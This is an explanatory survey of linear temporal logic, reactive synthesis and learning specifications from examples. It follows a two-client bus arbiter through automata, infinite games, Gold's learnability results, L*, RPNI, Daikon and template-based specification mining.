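# Learning Logical Specifications from Examples, and Reactive Synthesis for Constraining What Systems Do

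## Traces, temporal logic and the three problems

A formal specification describes in logic which behaviours of a system over time are acceptable. Researchers infer specifications from recorded examples of good and bad behaviour. In reactive synthesis, they use a specification to compute a controller that satisfies it whatever happens in the controller's environment. More recently, they have used specifications to block or explain the actions of systems that learned their behaviour from data. A difficulty in all of this work is that a formula that agrees with every example, or a controller that obeys every formula, may still not be what anyone wanted.

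### Reactive systems and the arbiter

The classical theory of program correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute an answer and stop. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this left out operating systems and real-time programs, which normally do not halt. An operating system is correct if it eventually grants every request it receives. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, defined reactive systems as those whose main role is to maintain an interaction with their environment. Their examples were operating systems, embedded systems and programs that control industrial plants.

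A standard small example is the arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, between two clients. Client 1 asks for the bus by raising the signal r1, and the arbiter lets it in by raising g1; r2 and g2 do the same for client 2. These four signals are the atomic propositions of the example, the basic facts that are true or false at each step. The environment sets the inputs r1 and r2, and the arbiter sets the outputs g1 and g2. A trace lists which propositions are true at step 0, step 1 and so on, without end. Here is one:

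| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5, 6, 7, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True at that step | r1, r2 | g1 | g2 | r1 | g1 | nothing |

Both clients request the bus at once, and client 1 gets it first, then client 2. Client 1 asks again and gets it again, and after that there are no more requests or grants. A computer can store this infinite trace because it ends in a loop. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) store each trace as two finite pieces, a beginning and a part that repeats forever. In the table, the beginning is steps 0 to 4 and the repeating part is a single empty step.

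### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (¬, ∧, ∨, →). Two temporal operators are basic, X ("next") and U ("until"):

- A proposition p is true at step i if it is among the facts listed for step i.
- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

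The other two are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

On the trace above, X g1 is true at step 0 because g1 holds at step 1, while X g2 is false at step 0. F g2 is true at steps 0, 1 and 2 and false from step 3 on, since client 2 never gets the bus after step 2. The formula ¬g2 U g1 is true at step 0 because client 2 gets no grant before client 1 gets one. With the clients swapped, ¬g1 U g2 is false at step 0 because client 1 gets a grant at step 1, before client 2 gets one.

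The arbiter's rules are three formulas, which Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, also take as their running example:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2): never both grants (mutual exclusion).
- G(r1 → F g1): a grant eventually follows every request of client 1 (response).
- G(r2 → F g2): the same for client 2.

The trace satisfies all three. No step has both grants, client 1's requests at steps 0 and 3 are granted at steps 1 and 4, and client 2's request is granted at step 2. Under the response rules, a grant at the same step as the request counts, and one grant can answer any number of earlier requests.

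LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but applies to traces that end. De Giacomo and Vardi explain in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that X φ is therefore false at the last step whatever φ is, and that G F φ, which requires φ infinitely often on an infinite trace, requires only that φ hold at the last step of a finite one. The example trace breaks client 1's response rule if it is cut after step 3 but satisfies it if cut after step 4.

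Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary in real time, such as a voltage. Its basic facts compare a signal with a constant, and its temporal operators carry time bounds. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković give an example in which the absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6 and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

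### Safety, liveness and finite automata

If the arbiter ever raises both grants at once, the log up to that step shows that mutual exclusion has been violated, and nothing later can repair it. No finite log can show a violation of response, because even if client 1 has waited a million steps, its grant may still come at the next one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this difference exact by treating a property as a set of infinite traces. A property is a safety property if every infinite trace outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to any trace in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite trace can be extended to one in the set. The paper's examples include mutual exclusion for safety and "guaranteed service", which is the arbiter's response rule, for liveness.

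They also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Let S contain the traces whose finite beginnings can all be continued into traces in P, and let L contain P together with every trace outside S. S is a safety property, and the intersection of S and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into a trace in L. Either it has a continuation in P, or all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. For example, φ U ψ is the intersection of "φ does not fail before ψ happens" and "ψ eventually happens".

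The difference matters when working from logs, because no finite log can refute a response rule. A negative example for such a rule has to be an infinite trace, such as "r1 at step 0, then nothing forever". If the rule sets a deadline, a finite log can refute it. *Safety Synthesis Sans Specification* (2020) includes an arbiter for n clients that must grant each request at most n − 1 steps after it arrives. For two clients the rule is G(ri → (gi ∨ X gi)), a safety property, and two steps of log are enough to show that an arbiter broke it.

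A finite automaton is another way to write a specification. It has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states. It goes through a trace step by step, and in a deterministic automaton (DFA) the current state and the facts true at that step determine the next state. A finite trace is accepted if the automaton is in an accepting state after the last step. An automaton for client 1's response rule needs only two states. It starts in "nothing pending", which is accepting, and a request without a grant moves it to "pending", which is not. A grant moves it back. On the example trace, it is in "pending" after step 3 and in "nothing pending" after step 4, which agrees with LTLf. For infinite traces, the usual convention, named after Büchi, is to accept if the automaton passes through accepting states infinitely often. With this convention, the same two states express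 the LTL rule.

Automata can express more properties than LTLf formulas can. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example "the trace has even length", which a two-state automaton can express but no LTLf formula can.

### Why a formula

A paragraph of English or a trained classifier might be enough to tell good runs from bad ones, but a logical formula is also something other programs can work with. An algorithm can check whether every trace of a finite-state machine satisfies a formula, and return a violating trace if one exists. Formulas can also be combined. Manna and Pnueli point out that someone writing a list of properties can add, drop or change one without changing the rest, and can verify each separately. A program can also evaluate a formula while a system runs, and intervene. Many authors give readability as a further reason to use formulas. Neider and Gavran call them "relatively easy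 for humans to comprehend", a claim that later experiments tested.

### Three problems on one arbiter

Suppose first that the arbiter's rules are lost and only logs remain, some marked good and some bad. Neider and Gavran define the learning problem as finding an LTL formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. A solution exists if no trace is marked both good and bad. For each pair of a good and a bad trace, a chain of X's can be used to describe the first step where they differ, and these descriptions can be combined into one formula. Because such a formula only restates the sample, Neider and Gavran ask for a smallest formula, measured by the number of its subformulas.

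A smaller formula is not necessarily the intended one, though. Suppose the only good example is the trace in the table, and the only bad one is a trace in which both clients send requests at step 0, both receive grants at step 1, and nothing happens afterwards. Mutual exclusion separates the two traces and has five subformulas. X ¬g2 also separates them and has only three, but it forbids only a grant to client 2 at step 1.

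More traces would rule that formula out, but they do not always help. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, consider logs of two processes that must not be in a critical section at the same time. From a good run, an existing learner may return the formula "process 0 is at its first instruction", which more traces cannot rule out because every run starts there. Their own tool, ATLAS, can find mutual exclusion once the analyst supplies a good part of the answer by requiring the form G φ, with no temporal operator inside φ, and asking for a formula that mentions the two critical sections as often as possible.

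Synthesis starts from the rules and looks for an arbiter that satisfies them. A controller is a finite-state machine that reads r1 and r2 and sets g1 and g2 at every step, and it must satisfy the rules for every infinite sequence of requests the clients might make. A specification is realizable if at least one such machine exists. The three arbiter rules are realizable, and very different machines satisfy them. Finkbeiner and Klein show one that issues a grant only when a request is open, and another that keeps granting the bus to the same client, whether or not it has asked, until the other client makes a request. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, add a machine that ignores the requests and alternates g1 and g2 forever. All three are correct, since a controller only has to satisfy the specification.

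*LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) reports that, given a variant of these rules that also forbids two grants in a row, the synthesis tool Strix produced a machine whose output does not depend on requests.

Manna and Pnueli described a simpler version of the problem, in which mutual exclusion is the only rule and a system that never lets any process into its critical section is therefore correct. They held that adding the missing liveness rule makes the specification complete, so that it admits only satisfactory solutions. The alternating machine shows that this is not true for the arbiter, because it meets both the mutual exclusion and liveness rules but is still unsatisfactory.

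Repairing the rules by hand is also easy to get wrong. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest strengthening the response rule to G(r1 ↔ F g1), so that grants depend on requests, but no arbiter can satisfy that rule. If client 1 makes no request at step 0, the rule forbids g1 from then on, and if the client then makes a request at step 1, the rule also requires a g1. A version that works uses the "weak until" operator, where φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. It keeps the original rule and adds ¬g1 W r1, which forbids grants before the first request, and G(g1 → X(¬g1 W r1)), which forbids another grant after each one until there is a new request.

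Other rules are realizable only under some assumption about the environment. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) requires a grant at the step right after each request, which is impossible under mutual exclusion when both clients send requests at the same step. The specification therefore takes the form "assumption implies guarantees", where the assumption G ¬(r1 ∧ r2) states that the clients never send requests at the same step. But if they ever do, the assumption is false and the whole formula is true whatever the arbiter does, so a synthesised arbiter may then leave both grants low forever.

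The remaining problem concerns a learned arbiter, such as a neural network that hands out grants after training on a reward for keeping the bus busy. Engineers can treat the network as a black box and monitor it, which Maler and Ničković describe as checking each individual run against the formula. This catches faults but does not guarantee that the system is correct. Alternatively, engineers can put a component between the network and the clients to change grants before they take effect.

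Such a component can easily enforce mutual exclusion by dropping one grant whenever the network raises both. Under the response rules, it never has to act at any particular step, because no finite delay violates them. With the two-step deadline, it sometimes has to act before the network has broken any rule. If both clients send requests at step 0 and the network grants neither, both grants fall due at step 1, where mutual exclusion forbids granting both. The component therefore has to force a grant at step 0. Working out in advance which steps require such intervention is itself a synthesis problem.

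## Controllers from logic, 1957 to 1989

Reactive synthesis began as a question about circuits, which the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957 at a summer institute at Cornell University. Given a requirement for a circuit written in a formal logic, the problem is to find equations "representing a circuit that satisfies the given requirement", or to determine that no such circuit exists (quoted in Thomas, 2008, *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*). Church's text appeared in 1960 as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*.

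The circuit never stops, and it must produce each output before the next input arrives. Thomas gives an example with one input bit and one output bit per step. Whenever the input is 1, the output must be 1. The output must never be 0 twice in a row. If the input is 0 infinitely often, the output must also be 0 infinitely often. A circuit that remembers only its last output can satisfy all three rules. It outputs 1 if the input is 1 or its last output was 0, and it outputs 0 otherwise.

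Later work on Church's problem mostly used S1S, the monadic second-order logic of one successor. S1S represents steps as natural numbers, and "for all" and "there exists" can apply to single steps or to sets of steps. In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner writes the arbiter's rules in S1S. The response rule for client 1 becomes ∀x (r1(x) → ∃y (y ≥ x ∧ g1(y))), which means that for every step x with a request, there is a step y, at x or later, with a grant.

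In the early 1960s, J. Richard Büchi showed how to translate any S1S formula into an automaton on infinite traces. The translation starts with small automata for the simplest parts of the formula and combines them, using intersection for "and" and complementation for "not". Each complementation can increase the number of states exponentially, so nested negations can cause repeated exponential increases, with no fixed limit on their number. Larry Stockmeyer studied this growth in a 1974 thesis and called the search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed".

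### Synthesis as an infinite game

Büchi and Landweber (1967), in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, solved Church's problem for every requirement in S1S. Their journal version came out in 1969, the year usually given for the solution. They treated the requirement as a game, an idea they credited to Robert McNaughton. At each step the environment chooses the inputs and the controller then chooses the outputs, and both know all the earlier moves. Over infinitely many steps, their choices produce a trace. The controller wins if the trace satisfies the requirement; otherwise the environment wins.

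A strategy gives a player's next move for every possible history, and a winning strategy beats every strategy of the opponent. A controller that satisfies the requirement whatever the environment does is therefore a winning strategy in this game. By the Büchi-Landweber theorem, one of the two players always has a winning strategy that a finite-state machine can play, and an algorithm can determine which player wins and construct the machine.

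For S1S specifications, the theorem guarantees that if any strategy wins, even one with unlimited memory, then some finite-state machine wins too. This is not obvious, because a controller could conceivably have to remember more and more of the history as the run went on. Nor is it obvious that either player has a winning strategy, since with the axiom of choice one can define infinite games in which neither does.

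Even a crude search therefore terminates. It lists all finite-state machines for the controller and for the environment, and tests each with an algorithm that checks whether a given machine wins. Since a winning machine exists on one side or the other, the search eventually finds it. A search that listed only controllers would run forever on an unrealizable requirement. Büchi and Landweber gave this search along with a direct construction, but doubted that the computers of the day could carry out a significant part of either.

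### Satisfiable and realizable

In the early 1980s, researchers began to construct programs from temporal logic instead. Pnueli (2006) recalls in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* that Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson, using different temporal logics, both concluded that a specification is realizable if and only if it is satisfiable. They looked for behaviour that satisfied the formula and extracted a program from that behaviour. Such a program is acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully, for example if the clients of an arbiter send requests when the program expects them. Pnueli and Rosner (1989) returned to Church's problem in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* and restated it for LTL, with the environment as an adversary.

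The rule G(g ↔ X r) is satisfiable but not realizable. It requires a grant at exactly those steps that come just before a request. A trace without any requests or grants satisfies it, and so does a trace with both at every step. But a controller has to set g at step 0 before it sees r at step 1. Pnueli remarks of a similar rule that realizing it "requires clairvoyance". If the controller raises g, the environment can break the rule by withholding a request at step 1, and if the controller leaves g low, the environment can break it by sending one.

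Every input sequence has a correct output sequence under this rule, in which g copies the next value of r. But the controller must set g before it receives that value. It would succeed if it could answer one step late. No fixed delay would be enough in an example from Thomas, where the output must be 1 at every step if the input is ever 1, and 0 at every step otherwise.

Other specifications would be unrealizable even if the controller knew every future input. Ye and Ruess (2024), in *Efficient Reactive Synthesis*, give the example G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → X ¬b), with input a and output b. If a holds at steps 0 and 1, b must hold at steps 1 and 2, but b at step 1 forbids b at step 2. No output is correct for that input. The formula is still satisfiable, because a trace in which a and b are always false satisfies it. Ye and Ruess repair the specification by assuming that a never holds twice in a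 row.

### From the formula to the automaton

The classical LTL synthesis algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, the automaton into a game, and a winning strategy for the game into a controller. The three arbiter rules can serve as an example.

The algorithm first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, whose states are essentially sets of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, if client 1 has made a request and received no grant, the set contains F g1 until a grant comes. The automaton is usually nondeterministic, so the same step can lead from one state to several next states. It accepts a trace if at least one possible path passes through accepting states infinitely often.

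A game needs a single next state after each pair of moves, so the algorithm has to make the automaton deterministic. For finite traces, the new automaton can keep track of all the states that the old one could be in. For infinite traces, deterministic Büchi automata are too weak. For example, none accepts exactly the traces that satisfy F G ¬r1, "from some step on, client 1 makes no more requests". If one did, it would reach an accepting state after enough steps without requests, and after one further request, enough steps without requests would bring it to an accepting state again. Repeating this forever gives a trace with infinitely many requests that passes through accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton would accept a trace that violates the formula.

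McNaughton proved in 1966 that deterministic automata are strong enough if acceptance can depend on the exact set of states that occur infinitely often. Most modern versions of the algorithm use the simpler parity condition. Every state has a whole number, called its colour, and the automaton accepts a trace if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. The Büchi condition is the special case in which accepting states have colour 0 and all others have colour 1.

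Two states are enough for F G ¬r1 under the parity condition. The automaton moves to a state of colour 1 after every step with a request and to a state of colour 2 after every step without one. If the requests never stop, the smallest recurring colour is 1 and the automaton rejects. If they stop, only colour 2 recurs and it accepts.

The arbiter's rules need only colours 0 and 1. A suitable automaton records whether each client has an open request and which client is under check, which makes eight states. If the client under check has no open request, the state has colour 0 and the check moves to the other client at the next step. Otherwise the state has colour 1 and the check stays with the same client. Two grants at the same step lead to a ninth state, a trap of colour 1 that the automaton never leaves. Outside the trap, colour 0 keeps recurring if and only if no request stays open forever.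 At the start there are no open requests and client 2 is under check, so the check moves to client 1 at step 0.

### From the game to the controller

The algorithm turns the automaton into a game by splitting each step into two moves. The environment picks one of the four combinations of r1 and r2, then the controller picks one of the four combinations of g1 and g2, and the automaton determines the next state. The game has 9 positions where the environment moves and 9 × 4 = 36 where the controller moves. The controller wins if the smallest recurring colour is even, which here means colour 0 has to recur.

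An algorithm can solve such games by working backwards from a set of target positions. *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) describes the basic operation. The algorithm adds every position where the controller has a move into the set and every position where all the environment's moves lead into it, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The controller can force the play to reach a target from every position in the final set. The controller has to reach colour 0 again and again, so the algorithm repeats the whole operation, each time discarding targets from which the controller cannot force another visit.

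In the arbiter game, the controller can force colour 0 in one round from every state except the trap. It does this by giving the bus to the client that will be under check after the current step. The controller can therefore win from the start, so the rules are realizable.

In a parity game, the winner always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. The controller can therefore use the automaton's states as its own. In each state, it reads the inputs, produces the outputs that the strategy prescribes, and moves to the automaton's next state. In the games that Büchi and Landweber solved, the winner depends on exactly which states recur, so a controller may also have to remember the order in which the play last visited the states. According to Thomas, a game with n states can require as many as n! memory states.

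### The arbiter that grants by turns

If the controller always grants the bus to the client being checked, every check succeeds and the other client is checked at the next step. The result is the machine that Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe, which alternates between the clients regardless of their requests. It uses only four of the nine states, and these four can be merged into two because the output depends only on whose turn it is.

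The same game has another simple winning strategy. The controller again looks first at the client that will be under check, but gives it the bus only if it has an open request. If it has none, the other client gets the bus if it has an open request, and if neither does, there is no grant. Here are both arbiters on the requests from the example trace:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
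| Requests | r1, r2 | none | none | r1 | none | none |
| Grants by turns | g1 | g2 | g1 | g2 | g1 | g2 |
| Grants on request | g1 | g2 | none | g1 | none | none |

Both arbiters satisfy mutual exclusion and the two response rules on every possible input. Both also win the game, since winning depends only on the recurrence of colour 0, so a tool may return either, depending on something as incidental as the order in which it tries the outputs. Preferring small machines does not help, because the alternating arbiter needs only two states, while Finkbeiner's machine that answers each request with a later grant has five.

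Fixed turns may work well if both clients are always busy. But if client 1 has nearly all the traffic, or if a grant wakes an idle client and wastes power, fixed turns satisfy the rules as written but are not what the designer meant. The designer can then add rules or, in methods published since 2023, give examples that exclude this arbiter.

Sometimes the environment wins the game, and this does reveal an omission in the specification. Pnueli's own arbiter follows a handshake in which a client raises its request and keeps it up until it gets a grant. The client lowers the request when finished, and only then may the arbiter withdraw the grant. Besides mutual exclusion, Pnueli requires each client's request and grant signals to agree infinitely often. The algorithm finds this specification unrealizable, because client 1 can get the bus and never lower its request. The arbiter can then never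 withdraw the grant, and client 2 waits forever. The specification lacks an assumption that clients eventually release the bus.

### Two exponentials

The classical algorithm takes time 2^(2^O(n)) on an LTL formula of length n, where O(n) means at most a constant times n. One of the two exponentials comes from translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, whose states are sets of subformulas. A formula of length n has at most about n subformulas, so there can be 2^O(n) such sets.

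The other exponential comes from making the automaton deterministic. Shmuel Safra's 1988 construction turns a Büchi automaton with N states into a deterministic one with 2^O(N log N) states, and no construction can do substantially better in general. With N = 2^O(n), this gives 2^(2^O(n)) states. If we ignore the constants, ten subformulas can lead to 2^10 = 1,024 states before this step and about 2^10,240 after it, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

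Solving the game does not add a third exponential. The time is polynomial in the number of states and exponential only in the number of colours, which is at most 2^O(n). Raising 2^(2^O(n)) to the power 2^O(n) gives 2^(2^O(n)) again.

The bound is tight. Rosner proved that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, a result Vardi dates to 1990 in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*. This means that the problem is among the hardest solvable in doubly exponential time, and that every algorithm for it needs at least that much time on some LTL formulas.

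Finkbeiner and Klein explain the high computational complexity of synthesis by the fact that some short formulas can be satisfied only by very large controllers. Suppose, for example, that the environment sends any number of n-bit words, then a marker, then one more word, and that the controller must raise a signal exactly if the last word also appeared before the marker. An LTL formula of length polynomial in n can require this by comparing words bit by bit. When the marker arrives, the controller must have recorded which of the 2^n possible words have appeared. It needs a different state for each of the 2^(2^n) possible sets of words, which is about 4.3 billion states for five-bit words.

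Finkbeiner and Klein consider the usual comparison with verification unfair. Checking a given machine against an LTL formula is in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but that input includes the machine. In synthesis, the machine is the output, so the complexity bound depends only on the length of the formula.

Two exponentials were a large improvement over S1S, where no fixed number of exponentials is enough. Most researchers still took the result to mean that synthesis was impractical. Pnueli wrote that it "doomed synthesis to be considered highly untractable" and discouraged research for a long time, and Bloem and colleagues date the revival to around 2005. Vardi answers the standard criticism by arguing that 2EXPTIME is only the worst case. The bound is for full LTL, and restricted fragments such as GR(1) avoid it.

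Synthesis faced obstacles besides the worst case. *Safraless compositional synthesis* describes both determinisation and solving the resulting parity games as "notoriously resistant to efficient implementation". It also criticises the theory for assuming a single complete specification, when engineers work with a list of properties that they keep adding to, deleting from and changing.

The classical algorithm constructs one controller that sees all the inputs. Finkbeiner reports that Pnueli and Rosner also studied systems of two independent processes that each see only their own inputs, and found that no algorithm can decide in general whether a specification is realizable for them. An arbiter with a separate circuit for each client would be such a system, although its three rules are easy to satisfy because two circuits that start together can take turns granting without exchanging signals.

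## Learning rules from examples, 1967 to 2015

Synthesis starts from a finished specification. Work on learning a specification from examples began separately, with the question of how a child can learn a language from hearing it. E. Mark Gold formulated this question mathematically in *Language identification in the limit* (1967). He treated a language as any set of finite strings, so the acceptable finite traces of an arbiter also form a language. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its strings.

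The learner receives an endless list of strings from an unknown language, one at a time. The list may contain repeats, but it includes every string in the language. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and stays the same, though it need not know when it has reached that point. To identify a class of languages, it must succeed on every language in the class and on every such list.

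This is easy if the class contains only finite languages. The learner guesses that the language consists of exactly the strings it has seen so far, and the guess is correct once every string in the language has appeared.

### Good behaviour alone

Gold proved that the problem becomes unsolvable if the class contains all finite languages and even one infinite language. Let L be the language of traces in which requests and grants alternate: rg, rgrg, rgrgrg and so on. Suppose a learner identifies every finite language and L. An adversary lists rg repeatedly. This is a complete list for the language {rg}, so the learner must eventually guess {rg}. Once it does, the adversary adds rgrg and repeats the two traces until the learner guesses {rg, rgrg}, then adds rgrgrg, and so on forever. The adversary lists every trace in L, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it does not identify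 L.

The regular languages include L and all the finite languages, so no learner can identify every regular language from good examples alone. An engineer who has only good logs of an arbiter faces the same difficulty. The rule "anything may happen" fits all the logs, and so does "only the recorded runs may happen". A new good log can refute the second rule but never the first, because a rule that is too permissive allows every good log. To choose a rule between these two, the engineer needs information that is not in the logs.

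Gold showed that a learner can identify every regular language from a list of all strings, each labelled as inside or outside the language. The learner goes through all finite automata, starting with the smallest, and guesses the first one that fits the labels so far. Every wrong automaton that comes before the right one eventually conflicts with a label, so the learner reaches the right one and stays with it.

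Another way around Gold's theorem is to consider fewer languages. According to *Inductive Inference and Language Learning*, many researchers concluded from the theorem that no interesting class was learnable from good examples, and the subject declined for almost a decade. In 1980 Dana Angluin characterised the classes that can be learned this way. Essentially, each language in the class must have a finite set of "telltale" strings that no smaller language in the class fully contains. Every finite class meets this condition, since one string is enough to rule out each smaller language. A tool that picks rules from a fixed finite list therefore avoids the problem Gold identified, provided that the logs eventually include everything the system can do.

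### The smallest automaton

Gold's learner for labelled examples may have to try a very large number of automata. As with LTL formulas, it is easy to find an automaton that fits the examples but only restates them, such as a tree with one branch for each example. Gold proved in *Complexity of automaton identification from given data* (1978) that finding the smallest automaton that fits is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2021) cites a 1993 result that rules out polynomial-time algorithms even if the automaton may be polynomially larger than the smallest one.

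These results concern a learner that must work with whatever sample it gets. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) lets the learner choose its own examples. Its algorithm, L\*, asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given trace is in the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

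Suppose each step of a trace is either a request r or a grant g. The teacher's rule accepts a trace if every grant answers an open request and no request is open at the end. The smallest automaton for this rule has three states: an accepting state "nothing open", a non-accepting state "request open", and a non-accepting trap that it enters after an unrequested grant.

L\* keeps its answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a trace, each column for a continuation, and each entry records whether the trace followed by the continuation is acceptable. If two traces have different rows, they lead to different states, because some continuation is acceptable after one but not the other.

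At first the only column is the empty continuation. The teacher accepts the empty trace ε and rejects r and g. These rejections require a second state, which L\* represents by r. L\* then asks about rr, which the teacher rejects, and rg, which the teacher accepts. Every answer now matches one of the two states, so L\* proposes a two-state automaton in which r and g both lead from the accepting start state to the rejecting state, and another g leads back. The teacher returns the counterexample gg, which the automaton accepts although it contains no request.

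L\* adds g and gg as rows and asks about their extensions. The rows for r and g both contain "no", but after one more grant the answers differ, since rg is acceptable and gg is not. L\* therefore adds the continuation g as a second column:

| Trace | Followed by nothing | Followed by g |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no |
| r | no | yes |
| g | no | no |
| gg | no | no |
| rr | no | yes |
| rg | yes | no |
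| gr, ggr, ggg | no | no |

The table has three different rows, which become the automaton's three states. The rows also determine the transitions. For example, rg has the same row as ε, so a grant after a request leads back to the start. The teacher confirms this automaton. L\* has used the answers for 14 different traces and proposed two automata.

For a language whose smallest automaton has n states, L\* makes at most n equivalence queries, because each counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row and there can be at most n distinct rows. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

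In practice, a teacher is hard to find. A running system can answer membership queries, but an equivalence query needs someone who already knows the rule. Engineers usually replace equivalence queries with many tests, which may miss a difference. When the system itself serves as the teacher, L\* learns what the system does, including its bugs. Even so, the algorithm has many uses in system design and verification, as Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, and researchers later applied it to neural networks.

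### Merging states

State merging, which needs no teacher, starts by arranging the example traces in a tree. Traces share a path until they differ, and the last state of each trace is labeled good or bad. The algorithm then tries to merge pairs of states. If a merged state has two successors for the same event, the algorithm merges those too. If any of these merges gives a state both labels, the algorithm undoes the original merge and any that followed from it.

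RPNI, which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992, tries merging pairs of states in a fixed order from the root outwards and keeps every merge that causes no conflict. It runs in polynomial time and finds the right automaton if the sample contains enough traces to block every wrong merge.

Suppose the sample for the rule above consists of the good traces ε, rg and rrg and the bad traces r, g and gg. RPNI finds an automaton with three states, but it accepts ggg. The traces r and gg are both bad, and no example continues gg, so the sample does not distinguish their states. RPNI merges them, so a third unrequested grant leads to the accepting state, just as a grant after a request does. RPNI finds the correct automaton if the sample also includes the bad traces gr, ggg and grg, which L\* asked its teacher about.

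RPNI never reconsiders a merge, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later. In 1998, Kevin Lang, Barak Pearlmutter and Rodney Price described evidence-driven merging, which compares the possible merges first and makes the one that brings together the most matching labels. A merge is more likely to be right if many examples could have contradicted it and none did.

### Invariants from running programs

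Engineers who wanted specifications for existing software usually had no teacher and no labelled bad runs, but they could record what their mostly working programs did. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, built Daikon, a tool that looks for invariants, which are properties that hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. Its input is a record of the values of all variables at the start and end of each procedure and, optionally, at the head of each loop.

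Daikon has a fixed list of candidate properties, such as a variable being constant or staying within a range, one variable being a linear function of two others, or an array being sorted. It tests each candidate on every suitable combination of variables. It drops a candidate at the first sample that contradicts it, and reports those that hold on enough samples.

To check Daikon's results, Ernst and colleagues ran it on programs from a textbook by David Gries that derives each program from a formal specification. Daikon found all the formally stated properties in two chapters. One program stores the sum of an array B of length N in S. The researchers ran this program on 100 random arrays with 7 to 13 elements, each between −100 and 100. Daikon correctly reported that S equals the sum of B at the end. It also reported that N is between 7 and 13 and that no element is below −100, which is true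 only of the test arrays. Daikon no longer reported these two properties when the researchers drew the lengths and elements from a different distribution.

Daikon also reported that N equals the size of B. Ernst and colleagues regard this as a crucial property that Gries had left out of the specification. But they point out that the same code could sum only the first part of a longer array, and no test used it this way. They could tell the property was intended because the book made Gries's purpose clear.

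### Automata from calls

Daikon's invariants describe single points in a program. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus looked instead for rules about the order in which programs call a library's functions. For example, a server has to create a network socket and prepare it before accepting connections, and should close it at the end. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, states the method's assumption: "Common behavior is correct behavior."

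Their tool records each call with its arguments and return value. For each call of a chosen kind, it collects the nearby calls that depend on the same objects, such as everything a program did with one socket. It replaces the values with standard names so similar uses look the same, then passes the resulting strings to a state-merging learner. The learner works without bad examples because it merges two states if the same short continuations are about equally likely after both. It produces an automaton with a frequency on each transition, and a last step removes the rarely used transitions.

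Ammons and colleagues used frequencies partly to get around Gold's theorem. The statistical version of the problem has no efficient general solution either, so they settled for a learner that works well in practice but has no guarantee.

They tested the tool on a rule from the manual of the X11 windowing system. A program that takes ownership of the "selection", the mechanism behind cut and paste, must pass on the timestamp of the event that prompted this. The tool did not find the rule when they trained it on the traces of all their programs together. The training set was small, and several traces violated the rule.

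They then added the programs one at a time. An expert checked the first specification and afterwards looked only at traces that did not fit the current one. Of 16 programs, four fitted without inspection. Six more were correct but did not fit because the specification was still too narrow, so the expert added them to the training set. Five violated the rule. Two of these had bugs, and the other three used the selection for their own communication protocol, an exception the manual did not mention. The final automaton had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the manual's text.

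### Templates

A simpler approach is to fix the form of the rule and search only for the events. The template G(x → XF y) means "every x is later followed by a y", where x and y are blanks. A mining tool fills the blanks with every pair of events from the log, checks each resulting formula on every trace, and returns the formulas that hold on all traces. Early tools supported only a few forms. Perracotta, for example, looked for events that strictly alternate, according to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025). *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) presented Texada, which accepts any LTL formula as a template and comes with 67 ready-made templates.

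The arbiter's example trace contains four events, r1, r2, g1 and g2, so there are 12 ways to fill this template with two of them. Six of the resulting formulas are true of the trace. Two are the response rules, G(r1 → XF g1) and G(r2 → XF g2). The other four are accidents of this run, including "every request of client 2 is later followed by a request of client 1", which would soon fail on more logs.

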